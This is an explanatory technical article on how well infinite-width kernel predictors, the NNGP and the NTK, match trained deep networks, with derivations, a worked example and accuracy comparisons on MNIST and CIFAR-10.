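# How well infinite-width kernel predictors such as the NNGP stand in for trained deep networks

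## What the NNGP predicts, and three meanings of "stand-in"

A neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) is the distribution over functions that a neural network with random weights approaches as its hidden layers grow infinitely wide. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. It is fully determined by its mean at each input and its kernel, which gives the covariance of its values at any two inputs. The NNGP has a mean of zero, and its kernel follows from the network's design.

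The infinitely wide network is easier to work with than an ordinary one because nobody has to train it. A single linear algebra formula computes its prediction from the kernel and a set of labelled examples. Researchers have used that prediction as a stand-in for trained deep networks, partly to understand them and partly, on small datasets, to replace them. But an ordinary network has finitely many units in each layer, and its weights come from gradient descent, which adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on the training examples. How much these differences affect image classification depends on the architecture and on n, the number of training images.

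### From random weights to a Gaussian process

Start with a single hidden layer of N units. Unit j forms a weighted sum h_j(x) of the d numbers that make up the input x, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinearity φ to the result. A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. The network's output is a weighted sum again:

z(x) = b + W₁ φ(h₁(x)) + … + W_N φ(h_N(x))

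Now draw every weight and bias independently at random from normal distributions with mean zero. Give the biases variance σ_b², the input weights variance σ_w²/d and the output weights variance σ_w²/N. All N units draw their incoming weights from the same distribution, so the N terms in the sum are independent and identically distributed, and the central limit theorem applies: as N grows, the sum tends to a normal distribution. Dividing the weight variance by N keeps the total from blowing up. The argument works equally well for the list of outputs at several inputs at once, which makes the random function z a Gaussian process. Its kernel is

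K¹(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(h(x)) φ(h(x′))]

where E is the average over the random incoming weights of one unit.

Radford Neal showed in 1994 that this limit exists for one hidden layer, but he did not supply a kernel that anyone could compute. Williams (1997), in *Computing with infinite networks*, worked out the average in closed form for sigmoidal and Gaussian-shaped units, which made exact prediction possible in time proportional to n³. He remarked that, paradoxically, "it may be easier to compute with infinite networks than finite ones". The alternative at the time was to sample the weights of a large finite network by Monte Carlo methods, which is slow. On a toy problem with one input, Williams found that a finite network needed hundreds of hidden units before it performed like the Gaussian process, though for some samples ten were enough.

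Depth took another two decades. In a network with two hidden layers, each second-layer unit receives a sum over first-layer units, which is normal in the limit. The sums arriving at two different second-layer units have zero covariance, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. The second layer therefore consists of independent, identically distributed units too, the central limit theorem applies once more, and so on up to any depth. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, set out this induction and wrote the kernel as a recursion over layers:

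K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x′)/d

Kˡ⁺¹(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)]

Here u and v are normal variables with mean zero, variances Kˡ(x, x) and Kˡ(x′, x′), and covariance Kˡ(x, x′). Each layer's calculation needs only these three numbers from the layer before, so it takes little compute even for deep networks.

The induction above has a gap. While the first layer is finite, the sums it passes to the next layer are only approximately normal, and the units that receive them are uncorrelated but not quite independent. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the widths to infinity one layer at a time. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved the harder case where all the layers widen together, possibly at different rates. Their theorem covers any continuous nonlinearity that grows at most linearly, including the ReLU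 and the sigmoid. They also measured the approach to the limit by comparing the outputs of 2,000 random ReLU networks on ten inputs with 2,000 draws from the matching Gaussian process. At every depth, the distance between the two samples shrank as the networks widened, but at a given width it was larger for deeper networks.

The Gaussian process limit also holds for networks that aren't fully connected. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (Yang, 2019) gives a general condition that covers convolutional networks, which use the same weights at many positions in an image. If the output weights are drawn independently of everything in the hidden layers, the output tends to a Gaussian process as the network widens.

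### The prediction formula

So far the process describes a network before it has seen any data. To learn from data, write D for the n training inputs and t for the column of their n labels, and suppose each label equals the function's value plus normal noise of variance s². The labels and the function's value at a new input x* then have a joint normal distribution, and conditioning on the labels is a textbook operation. The average prediction, or posterior mean, is

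f(x*) = K(x*, D) (K(D, D) + s²I)⁻¹ t

K(x*, D) is the row of n kernel values between the new input and each training input, K(D, D) is the n × n table of kernel values among the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The same conditioning also gives error bars, since each prediction has variance K(x*, x*) − K(x*, D)(K(D, D) + s²I)⁻¹K(D, x*). Kernel ridge regression, a standard method with no Bayesian motivation, gives the same formula for the mean. There, s² is a regularisation constant added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, and experimenters often choose it for accuracy, even when they don't believe their labels are noisy.

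The formula needs numerical labels, but image classes are categories, so researchers usually treat classification as regression. Lee and colleagues gave the Gaussian process one output for each of ten classes, with a target of 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for each of the others, so that the targets average zero. The predicted class is the one with the largest output. To make the comparison fair, they trained their finite networks on squared error against the same targets, although practitioners usually train classifiers with cross-entropy loss.

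For the ReLU, the average in the recursion has a closed form that Cho and Saul published in 2009:

Kˡ⁺¹(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(Kˡ(x, x) Kˡ(x′, x′)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

where θ is the angle whose cosine is Kˡ(x, x′)/√(Kˡ(x, x) Kˡ(x′, x′)).

### Two training points, by hand

This example uses one hidden ReLU layer, weight variance σ_w² = 2, no bias and no label noise. The training inputs are (1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label 0. The test input is the unit vector halfway between them, (0.707, 0.707).

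Since d = 2, the factor σ_w²/d equals 1 and K⁰ is the dot product of the inputs. All three inputs have length 1, so the square root in the ReLU formula is also 1. The kernel therefore reduces to (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π, where θ is the angle between the two inputs.

| Pair of inputs | θ | K¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Any input with itself | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 90° | 1/π = 0.318 |
| Test input and either training input | 45° | 0.755 |

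The two training inputs have a dot product of zero, but the kernel gives them a similarity of 0.318 because they activate some of the same random ReLU units.

The training matrix K(D, D) has 1 on the diagonal and 0.318 off it. Its inverse has 1.113 on the diagonal and −0.354 off it. Multiplying by the labels (1, 0) gives the coefficients (1.113, −0.354), and the prediction at the test input is

0.755 × 1.113 + 0.755 × (−0.354) = 0.573

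At (1, 0) the same coefficients give 1.113 − 0.318 × 0.354 = 1, and at (0, 1) they give 0.318 × 1.113 − 0.354 = 0. The process fits both labels exactly, as it does whenever s² is zero and the matrix has an inverse. At the test input the variance is 0.134, which is a standard deviation of 0.37.

The prediction midway between a point labelled 1 and a point labelled 0 is 0.573 rather than 0.5 because nothing in the model makes predictions average out to the mean of the labels. With labels 0.5 and −0.5 the prediction would be exactly zero, which is a reason to centre the targets, as Lee and colleagues did. If the original labels were kept and a second output were added for the second class, trained on the labels (0, 1), it would also give 0.573, and the two classes would tie, as the symmetry of the problem requires.

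The predictions also depend on the constants. Raising s² to 0.1 moves the predictions at the two training points to 0.901 and 0.029 and lowers the one at the midpoint to 0.533. Adding depth changes the kernel, raising the similarity of the two perpendicular inputs from 0.318 with one hidden layer to 0.494 with two and 0.605 with three. Lee and colleagues point out that this flattening continues until the kernel takes nearly the same value for every pair of inputs. The kernel's information about the data then lies in ever smaller differences, which computer arithmetic eventually cannot resolve. An "NNGP prediction" is therefore always a prediction for a chosen depth, nonlinearity, σ_w², σ_b² and s².

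### Where the labels enter, and where they do not

The formula uses the labels once, in the final multiplication. In the example, f(x*) = 0.573 t₁ + 0.573 t₂, and the two weights of 0.573 depend only on the inputs, so they would be the same if the labels were (0, 1) or (5, −3). The process computes how similar the test point is to each training point without using any labels.

This holds for every NNGP, since the recursion that builds the kernel depends on the inputs, variances and φ but not on t. In their *Lecture notes*, Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) describe two competing terms that determine which kernel is most probable given the data. The term from the random weights grows in proportion to the width N, and the term from the labels grows in proportion to the number of training examples n. As N goes to infinity with n fixed, the first term dominates, so the hidden layers keep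 the distribution of weights they started with and only the output weights respond to the training set. Helias and colleagues describe the inner part of the network as very "stiff".

This limit lacks feature learning, in which hidden units become selective for input patterns that matter for the task, so that the network's internal measure of similarity changes in response to the labels. A finite network trained on pictures of cats and dogs can learn to treat two cats as similar even if their pixels differ greatly. The NNGP can do so only if its fixed kernel already rates them as similar. This restricts which functions the NNGP favours and how many examples it needs to find a good one, but not necessarily which functions it can represent.

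The derivation also shows that the limit should be reliable when n is small relative to N. Helias and colleagues let n and N go to infinity together at a fixed ratio to obtain a theory that includes feature learning. A network with 2,000 units per layer and 45,000 training images is well outside the small-n regime, so only an experiment can show whether the NNGP still describes it.

### The neural tangent kernel

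Bayesian conditioning is one way to teach an infinitely wide network. Gradient descent is another, and it leads to a different kernel. Under gradient descent with very small steps, a training example x_i pushes the prediction at x by an amount proportional to its current error, t_i − f(x_i), times

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to all the weights at the two inputs. Jacot and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave this quantity its name, NTK for short, and proved that in the limit of infinite width it stops depending on the random starting weights and stays constant throughout training. Training is then equivalent to a kernel method. Run it to the end on squared error, average over random starting weights, and the prediction is Θ(x*, D) Θ(D, D)⁻¹ t, the NNGP formula with a new kernel and no noise term.

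The kernel can stay constant while training changes the weights because the change is spread thinly across many weights. In the scaling that Jacot and colleagues used, each weight starts at a size of order 1 and moves by an amount of order 1/√N. No single hidden unit changes noticeably, but N small movements add up to a large change in the output. This is called the kernel regime, or lazy regime, and it depends on the scaling as well as the width. In their survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov find that in a two-layer example with the scaling practitioners normally use, the suitably normalised kernel keeps evolving even at infinite width.

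The NNGP and the NTK differ in which layers are trained. Golikov and colleagues show that if the hidden layers of an infinitely wide network are frozen at their random values and only the output weights are trained, the NTK equals the NNGP kernel, and the trained networks, taken over all random starts, follow the NNGP posterior exactly. Training every layer adds terms from the hidden weights to Θ. For the one-layer ReLU network in the worked example, the extra term is cos θ (π − θ)/π. It raises the diagonal entries from 1 to 2 and the similarity to the test point from 0.755 to 1.286, but leaves the 0.318 between the training points unchanged because their cosine is zero. At the midpoint, the NTK prediction is 0.555 and the NNGP prediction is 0.573. The two are close here but may not be on real images.

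The NTK does not restore feature learning, because its kernel does not depend on the labels either. Golikov and colleagues give an example that applies to any fixed kernel. Each picture in a dataset contains two objects, one from each of two separate sets of classes, and the pictures can be labelled by either the first object or the second. Two pictures that share a label under the first scheme may have different labels under the second, but the kernel assigns them the same similarity in both cases, so it cannot suit both tasks well. A network that adapts its hidden layers can learn a different measure of similarity for each task.

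### Two substitutions at once

Using the NNGP in place of a trained network means making two replacements. Infinite width replaces finite width, and Bayesian averaging replaces gradient training. Bayesian averaging never settles on one set of weights. It considers every possible set, weights each by how probable it was to begin with and how well it fits the data, and averages the resulting predictions. The two replacements are independent of each other, which gives four kinds of model:

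| | Finite width | Infinite width |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient training, all layers | Ordinary trained network | NTK |
| Bayesian averaging | Bayesian neural network | NNGP |

Moving along a row changes only the width, and moving down a column changes only the method of learning. The stand-in changes both, going from the top left corner to the bottom right. A discrepancy between those corners could come from either change, and close agreement could result from two errors that cancel.

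Some of these moves have more theoretical support than others. For the bottom row, Lee and colleagues note that a network trained in a fully Bayesian way would be certain to approach the NNGP as it widened. They had no such guarantee for their own networks, which they trained with a variant of stochastic gradient descent, but the accuracy of those networks also approached the NNGP's as width grew. They took this as a hint that gradient descent may resemble Bayesian inference in some regimes. For the top row, *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proved that a wide network in training behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. The result is exact only at infinite width, but the paper also found excellent agreement at practical sizes between the predictions of the original network and its linear version.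 The move along the right-hand column is harder to justify. When all layers train, the infinitely wide network's predictions still form a Gaussian process over random initializations, but Golikov and colleagues report that no choice of prior makes that process a Bayesian posterior.

The NNGP's posterior mean is an average over infinitely many networks, whereas an experimenter usually trains one. In the worked example, single draws from the posterior have a mean of 0.573 and a standard deviation of 0.37. The squared error of a group's mean prediction is lower than the average squared error of its members by exactly the variance of their predictions. So a kernel that outperforms one trained network may do so partly because it averages, and it would be fairer to compare it with the mean of many networks trained from different random starts.

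### Three ways to be faithful

Researchers who report that the NNGP "matches" a trained network can mean quite different things by it.

The weakest claim is that both models classify the same share of test images correctly. Lee and colleagues tested this on two standard image collections and found that the best NNGP was generally as accurate as their best fully connected networks or more accurate. Models with equal accuracy can still behave very differently. Two classifiers that are each right on 55% of images could disagree on as many as 90% of them, if they never misclassified the same image. Lee and colleagues also chose the best settings separately for each method, and for 1,000 handwritten digits the best ReLU network had two hidden layers while the best ReLU NNGP had twenty. This is a fair way to compare the two methods, but it gives little evidence about whether a particular network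 behaves like its own infinite limit.

A stricter test is whether the NNGP and the network give the same numerical output on individual inputs, and ideally the same uncertainty. Matthews and colleagues ran this test for the bottom row of the table, where only the width changes. They used long Monte Carlo runs to sample Bayesian networks with three hidden layers of 50 units, and compared these with the exact Gaussian process on six small regression problems. The two models agreed closely on five of them. On a four-point version of the XOR problem, for example, their posterior means differed by 0.064 on average. The exception was a dataset on the resistance of yacht hulls, which had 100 training points and six input variables, the most of any of the problems. There the two models made clearly different predictions, and the finite network's were better on average. Matthews and colleagues warn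 against extrapolating from their small problems to large datasets. They kept the problems small because sampling was slow. One run with 100 training points took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds.

Matching learning curves is another, separate requirement. A learning curve plots test error against the number of training examples, n, and two models can have equal error at one n but very different errors at another. Suppose two models have equal error at 1,000 examples, but one's error falls in proportion to n^(−1/4) and the other's in proportion to n^(−1/2). At 100,000 examples, the second model's error is about a third of the first's. Feature learning should produce this kind of difference, since Helias and colleagues describe its benefit as reducing the number of samples a network needs, compared with the NNGP, to reach a given accuracy. A comparison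 at a single small n could miss that benefit.

Two models that make the same predictions at every n also pass the other tests, but equal accuracy at one n doesn't imply equal predictions, or equal accuracy at other values of n. Learning curves also take the most computation to check for a kernel, because solving for the coefficients takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n². Ten times as many images therefore require a thousand times as much computation. Golikov and colleagues put the limit of the direct method at roughly 10,000 examples and call it infeasible from about 100,000 without major optimisations. The comparisons are therefore easiest to run at small n, which is also where, in theory, the NNGP is most likely to match trained networks.

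## Fully connected networks on 1,000 to 50,000 images

In the first large comparison, Lee and colleagues computed exact NNGP predictions from as many as 50,000 training images. Building the kernel matrix took 90 to 140 seconds per layer on 64 processors, and solving for predictions on 1,000 test images took another 180 to 220 seconds. The accuracies are long out of date as benchmarks, but researchers are still trying to explain the pattern in them.

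### The 2018 comparison

The images came from MNIST (small grey scans of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The networks were fully connected, so every first-layer unit received every pixel and the architecture did not encode which pixels were neighbours. The NNGP kernel for such a network depends only on the lengths and dot products of the inputs, so shuffling the pixels in the same way in every image would leave the NNGP's predictions unchanged.

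Lee and colleagues trained the networks on squared error with Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. For each combination of training-set size, depth, width and nonlinearity (ReLU or the S-shaped tanh), they tried about 250 random settings of the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and initial variances. For the NNGP, they tried 900 pairs of σ_w² and σ_b² at each depth. They started the noise term s² at 10⁻¹⁰ and raised it only when the linear solver failed. They used a separate validation set to select the best model in each family, and the table gives the selected models' accuracy on 10,000 test images.

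| Training images | Nonlinearity | Best network (%) | Best NNGP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | ReLU | 92.52 | 92.79 |
| MNIST, 1,000 | tanh | 92.54 | 92.66 |
| MNIST, 10,000 | ReLU | 97.71 | 97.65 |
| MNIST, 10,000 | tanh | 97.45 | 97.73 |
| MNIST, 50,000 | ReLU | 98.64 | 98.75 |
| MNIST, 50,000 | tanh | 98.57 | 98.79 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | ReLU | 32.25 | 36.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | tanh | 33.78 | 37.02 |
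| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | ReLU | 45.45 | 47.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | tanh | 44.29 | 47.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | ReLU | 53.13 | 55.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | tanh | 50.34 | 55.58 |

The NNGP is more accurate than the trained network in 11 of the 12 pairings, but the MNIST results are close to a tie. Its one loss, with ReLU and 10,000 training digits, is by six of the 10,000 test images, or 0.06 points. The choice of test images alone gives an accuracy near 97.7% a standard error of about 0.15 points. On CIFAR-10 the standard error is about 0.5 points and the smallest gap is 2.35 points, so the NNGP's lead there is too large to be explained by the choice of test images.

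The paper's appendix compares the NNGP with trained networks in 36 pairings, covering nine training-set sizes per collection, starting at 100 images. The NNGP is more accurate in 31 of them, including all 18 on CIFAR-10. Four of the five pairings where the network is more accurate use 500 digits or fewer, and its lead there is about half a point at most. With ReLU on CIFAR-10, the NNGP's lead ranges from 0.6 to 3.8 points across the nine sizes, with no clear trend. The networks therefore did not catch up as the training set grew 450-fold, though one would expect them to if they were using the extra images to learn better features. The unevenness of the gap also suggests that luck in tuning accounts for a point or two.

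Some of the NNGP's lead may come from averaging, since each network in the table is a single training run. A later controlled study, *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), found that averaging an ensemble of fully connected networks matches the NNGP's performance.

### Wider networks came closer

Two findings suggested that the NNGP described the trained networks as well as being a competitive alternative to them. First, as the networks got wider, both their accuracy and their squared error approached the NNGP's. Second, in a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues compared 180 networks with five hidden layers, trained using cross-entropy loss and random training settings, that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. The widest networks consistently did best on new images.

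The networks selected by tuning follow this pattern less closely. Only 11 of the 36 have 5,000 units per layer, the largest width among them. Of the eight trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images or fewer, seven have at most 500 units per layer. Some of this is probably noise, since a narrower network can come out best by chance when hundreds of runs are compared on one validation set.

Width can also help for a reason that doesn't involve a fixed kernel. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments that subtract each network's starting output from its current one and multiply the result by a constant α. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the labels, so the network stays in the lazy regime. When α is small, the weights have to move further and the hidden layers change. The network switches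 between the two regimes at a value of α proportional to 1/√N, where N is the width.

The main experiments used networks with three hidden layers, trained on 10,000 images of clothing sorted into two classes. In both regimes, wider networks did better, and the random variation between networks trained from different starting weights shrank in proportion to 1/√N. Once Geiger and colleagues averaged the predictions of 20 networks, the test error hardly depended on width, so much of the gain from width comes from reducing this variation. This gain would appear even if wide networks were approaching a limit with feature learning, so by itself it is weak evidence that they were approaching the NNGP.

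Theory now guarantees that trained networks converge to a kernel method, but the kernel is the NTK rather than the NNGP, and the required widths are enormous. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers fully connected networks with smooth, bounded nonlinearities such as tanh, trained by full gradient descent. It proves that the mean squared difference between the network and the matching infinite-width kernel method is at most a constant times d(ηT)⁴/N, where d is the input dimension, η the step size, T the number of steps and N the width. To reach the best possible error rate, the width must also grow as a power of n, the number of training images. That power is 2.5 if the target function only just belongs to the class of functions the kernel can represent and nothing more is known about the kernel. For 1,000 images, this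 gives about 30 million units per layer before multiplying by d and a constant, whereas the networks in the 2018 table had at most 5,000.

Experiments suggest that rough agreement starts at much smaller widths. In *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025) trained 150 networks at each training-set size on MNIST and CIFAR images, with only 30 units in each hidden layer. They compared the networks' average individual test loss with the infinite-width NTK prediction of the same quantity, so neither figure benefited from averaging outputs across networks. The losses were similar in size and fell at similar rates as the training set grew. But the comparison uses logarithmic axes, where accuracy gaps of the size in the 2018 table might not show.

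### The uncertainty estimates

Lee and colleagues also tested the NNGP's error bars. They sorted test images by the squared error that the NNGP predicted, compared predicted with actual error in groups of 100, and found the two highly correlated. The paper's abstract describes the actual error as the trained network's, while its results section refers only to "prediction error". If it was the network's error, the finding makes the NNGP more useful as a stand-in, because the NNGP can flag images on which a network is likely to fail.

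The variance formula contains the inputs but not the labels, so it measures how poorly the training images cover a test image, not whether nearby training images belong to different classes. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the error bars are the right size.

Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, compared a fully connected network with the corresponding Gaussian process on CIFAR-10. They passed the Gaussian process's outputs through a softmax, the function networks normally use to produce class probabilities. The resulting posterior has no exact formula, so they sampled from it. The Gaussian process reached 51.8% accuracy and the network 48.7%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.072 for the Gaussian process and 0.209 for the network. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none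 of the CIFAR-10 classes, the Gaussian process had a mean confidence of 0.34 and the network 0.54.

The network in this comparison used the initial variances that suited the Gaussian process. When Adlam and colleagues tuned all the network's settings, its accuracy improved but its calibration stayed about the same. The NNGP is therefore a poor substitute for a trained network when estimating confidence, even where their accuracy is similar, because the network is much more overconfident than the NNGP.

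### Why the variances matter

The NNGP's accuracy depends heavily on σ_w² and σ_b², especially in deep kernels. The ReLU recursion shows why. For an input paired with itself, θ is zero and the formula reduces to

Kˡ⁺¹(x, x) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2) Kˡ(x, x)

In a ReLU network, the pre-activation variance settles at σ_b²/(1 − σ_w²/2) as depth increases if σ_w² is below 2, and grows without limit if σ_w² is above 2. This boundary is called the critical line. With σ_w² = 4, the variance grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 50 layers.

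When σ_w² is below 2, the problem is that the kernel flattens with depth. Once Kˡ(x, x) has settled, each layer multiplies a small gap between 1 and the similarity of two inputs (their kernel value divided by the diagonal value) by roughly σ_w²/2. After 50 hidden layers, the gap for two perpendicular inputs of squared length d is about 0.012 on the critical line, where σ_w² = 2 and there is no bias. With σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 1, the gap is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is the size of the rounding error in double-precision arithmetic, so the NNGP's predictions are no better than chance.

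For tanh, the critical line separates an "ordered" phase from a "chaotic" one. In the ordered phase, the random biases dominate, and because all inputs receive the same biases, they end up looking alike. In the chaotic phase, the random weights dominate and push even similar inputs apart, until every pair of different inputs has the same similarity. In both phases, the differences that carry information decay exponentially with depth. They decay more slowly only on the critical line.

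Lee and colleagues measured test accuracy across the grid of variances. Accuracy was highest along this line and dropped faster with distance from it in deeper kernels. The best settings fit the calculation. With 100, 200 and 500 training digits, the best ReLU kernel had 100 layers and σ_w² = 1.79, just below the line. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, the best kernel had only three layers, and σ_w² = 3.31 did not hurt its accuracy.

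Earlier work had shown that the same line limits how deep a finite network can be and still train, so the NNGP resembles the networks in this respect. But the best ReLU network at 45,000 images, which also had three layers, used σ_w² = 0.53 and σ_b² = 0.01, compared with the NNGP's 3.31 and 1.86.

### Did representation learning help?

Lee and colleagues wrote that networks are supposed to owe their power to learning flexible representations, whereas the NNGP's representations are fixed. They found "no salient performance advantage" to learning representations. This fairly summarizes the table, but it needs several qualifications as a claim about representation learning.

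The 2018 networks fell well short of what fully connected networks can do. They ignored the arrangement of the pixels and trained without dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images). Their best CIFAR-10 accuracy was 53%, where guessing gives 10%. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) includes a ten-layer fully connected baseline with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Its test accuracy levelled off at around 67%, almost certainly on CIFAR-10, and the paper's modified update rules raised it further. The 67% baseline is 11 points above the best NNGP of 2018, but the training recipes differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to feature learning.

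Lee and colleagues also compared only scores, not predictions on individual images, and they didn't measure how much the hidden layers changed during training. Nearly equal scores could mean that the networks learned features that didn't help, or that they hardly learned any.

Geiger and colleagues' method separates these possibilities because it switches feature learning on and off in the same architecture. With 10,000 images, fully connected networks did better in the lazy regime, without feature learning, on MNIST, handwritten letters, clothing and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 they did so with both plain gradient descent and Adam. Feature learning was slightly ahead only on a version of MNIST that kept just the ten directions in which the digits vary most. All of these were two-class problems, made by merging the original classes at random. Within that limit, the result is stronger than Lee and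 colleagues' remark, because it shows that learning features made the networks worse on most of these datasets.

Petrini et al. (2022, *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*) found the same on three image datasets over a range of training-set sizes. They averaged their feature-learning networks over many initializations, so averaging gave the kernel, here the NTK, no special advantage.

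Their explanation is that feature learning in a fully connected network concentrates the hidden units on a few directions in the input space. This helps when the label depends on only a few directions. But the class of a photograph hardly changes when the image is slightly stretched or bent, and a function built from a few directions varies too sharply under such changes. Petrini and colleagues tested this by deforming test images so that each pixel moved by about one position, and comparing the change in output with the change from random noise of the same size. The lazy predictors were consistently less sensitive to the deformations.

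In theory, too, a well-tuned NNGP should be hard for a simple network to beat. In *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning*, Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues (2023) analysed Bayesian networks with one fully connected hidden layer, letting n and N grow together at a fixed ratio. In that limit, the labels change the kernel only by multiplying it by a single number. Changing the variance of the output weights does the same, so an NNGP with the right variance can match any such network. When s² is zero, the multiplier cancels out of the posterior mean and affects only the error bars.

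A thesis, *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), reports that the finite-width theory predicted the errors of one-hidden-layer Bayesian networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 better than the infinite-width limit did. But Aiudi and colleagues note that their result may not hold for ordinary optimisers, for a different scaling of the last layer, or when n is close to the number of weights in the network.

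Fully connected networks can still benefit greatly from feature learning on other tasks. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained them on artificial functions whose output depends on only a few input directions. With more than about 1,000 examples, the networks' error was orders of magnitude lower than that of their own NTK.

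The same paper also shows why measuring the change in the hidden layers would not have settled the question in 2018. Göring and colleagues compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled labels, which offer nothing to learn that carries over to new examples. With enough data, the true labels seemed to change the kernel more, but rescaling the network's output removed that difference and barely changed the test error. The size of the change in a network's representation is therefore a poor guide to whether the change is useful, and comparing test errors, as Lee and colleagues did, still gives more direct evidence.

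## How architecture changes the comparison on all of CIFAR-10

Unlike the fully connected networks in the 2018 comparison, a convolutional network uses the arrangement of the pixels. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the layer's input, usually 3 × 3 pixels, and the layer applies each filter, a small set of weights, at every position. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, and the network's width N is its number of channels per layer.

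After the last convolution, a CNN has a grid of values for each channel, which it must turn into ten class scores. A CNN-VEC flattens the grids into one list and gives every entry its own output weight. A CNN-GAP averages each channel over all positions (global average pooling) and gives each channel a single output weight. Both designs have the same hidden layers, but the infinite CNN-VEC performs better than its plainly trained finite counterpart, while the infinite CNN-GAP performs worse than its finite counterpart.

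### A matched comparison

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee et al., 2020) is a controlled study of three architectures. The fully connected network (FCN) had three layers of 2,048 units, and the CNN-VEC and CNN-GAP each had eight layers of 512 channels. All three used ReLU units with σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.01, close to the critical line, and were trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images.

The team's base case stayed as close as possible to the theory. The finite networks minimised squared error with small, constant gradient steps and no regularisation, and trained until they fitted nearly all the training images. The NNGP and NTK used the same architectures and variances, and the team chose their diagonal regularisation using 5,000 validation images. The team then changed one or two aspects of the finite networks' training at a time.

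They did all this in two scalings, the standard one and the NTK scaling of Jacot and colleagues, which divides the weights by √N inside the network. Both scalings can represent the same functions, but gradient steps and regularisation affect them differently. Where the table has a pair of numbers, the first is for the standard scaling and the second for the NTK scaling.

| Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | FCN | CNN-VEC | CNN-GAP |
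|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | 47.8 / 46.2 | 56.7 / 60.7 | 80.3 / 80.6 |
| Large learning rate | 49.1 / 48.1 | 62.2 / 60.7 | 80.9 / 82.4 |
| Weight decay | 49.8 / 54.3 | 57.2 / 61.3 | 81.7 / 81.2 |
| Weight decay, early stopping | 49.8 / 54.3 | 67.1 / 75.9 | 81.1 / 81.2 |
| Weight decay, early stopping, large learning rate | 55.3 / 55.4 | 69.0 / 77.5 | 83.0 / 82.4 |
| Average of 64 base networks | 58.1 / 58.1 | 67.3 / 71.3 | 84.2 / 85.2 |
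| Base network, whitened images | 44.3 / 44.9 | 57.4 / 61.4 | 84.9 / 83.8 |
| NNGP | 58.6 | 66.7 | 78.0 |
| NNGP, whitened images | 59.7 | 69.4 | 83.5 |
| NNGP, whitened and augmented images | 62.4 | 73.2 | 84.8 |
| Network with augmented images, weight decay, early stopping, large learning rate | 67.4 / 69.4 | 83.0 / 85.6 | 86.5 / 86.7 |

The plain NNGP is 11 to 12 points ahead of the base networks for the FCN and 6 to 10 points ahead for the CNN-VEC, but 2 to 3 points behind for the CNN-GAP.

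The best NNGP scores, 62.4%, 73.2% and 84.8%, all depend on data augmentation. Finite networks trained on augmented images beat the NNGP on every architecture, including the fully connected one. So the finding that the NNGP matches or beats a fully connected network holds only when both use only the original images.

Augmentation is harder to use with a kernel. A network can train on newly shifted and mirrored copies in every pass through the data with little extra computation, but every copy adds a row and a column to the kernel matrix. The team instead drew 50 augmented versions of the training set (32 for the CNN-GAP), solved the kernel problem separately for each, and averaged the predictions. Solving for all 50 together would have needed a matrix with 2,500 times as many entries as the matrix for one version. The separate solutions ignore all similarities between images in different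 versions, so some of the network's lead with augmentation may reflect limited computation rather than a limit of the kernel.

The NTK did no better than the NNGP. Without whitening or augmentation, it scored 58.1 to 58.3% for the FCN, 66.6 to 66.8% for the CNN-VEC and 77.0% for the CNN-GAP. With both, it scored 1 to 3 points below the NNGP. The NNGP corresponds to training only the last layer, but that alone doesn't explain the finite networks' advantage, because the NTK describes a network whose hidden layers also train.

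### Variance, learning rate and weight decay

Random starting weights account for nearly all of the gap between the base FCN and the NNGP. Averaging the outputs of 64 base FCNs with different starting weights raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points to 58.1%, half a point below the NNGP. The mean squared errors were also nearly equal, at 0.030 for the averaged networks and 0.031 for the NNGP. An average of linearised FCNs reached 57.9 to 58.0% accuracy. These similar results are what one would expect if the base FCN is a noisy version of a kernel method.

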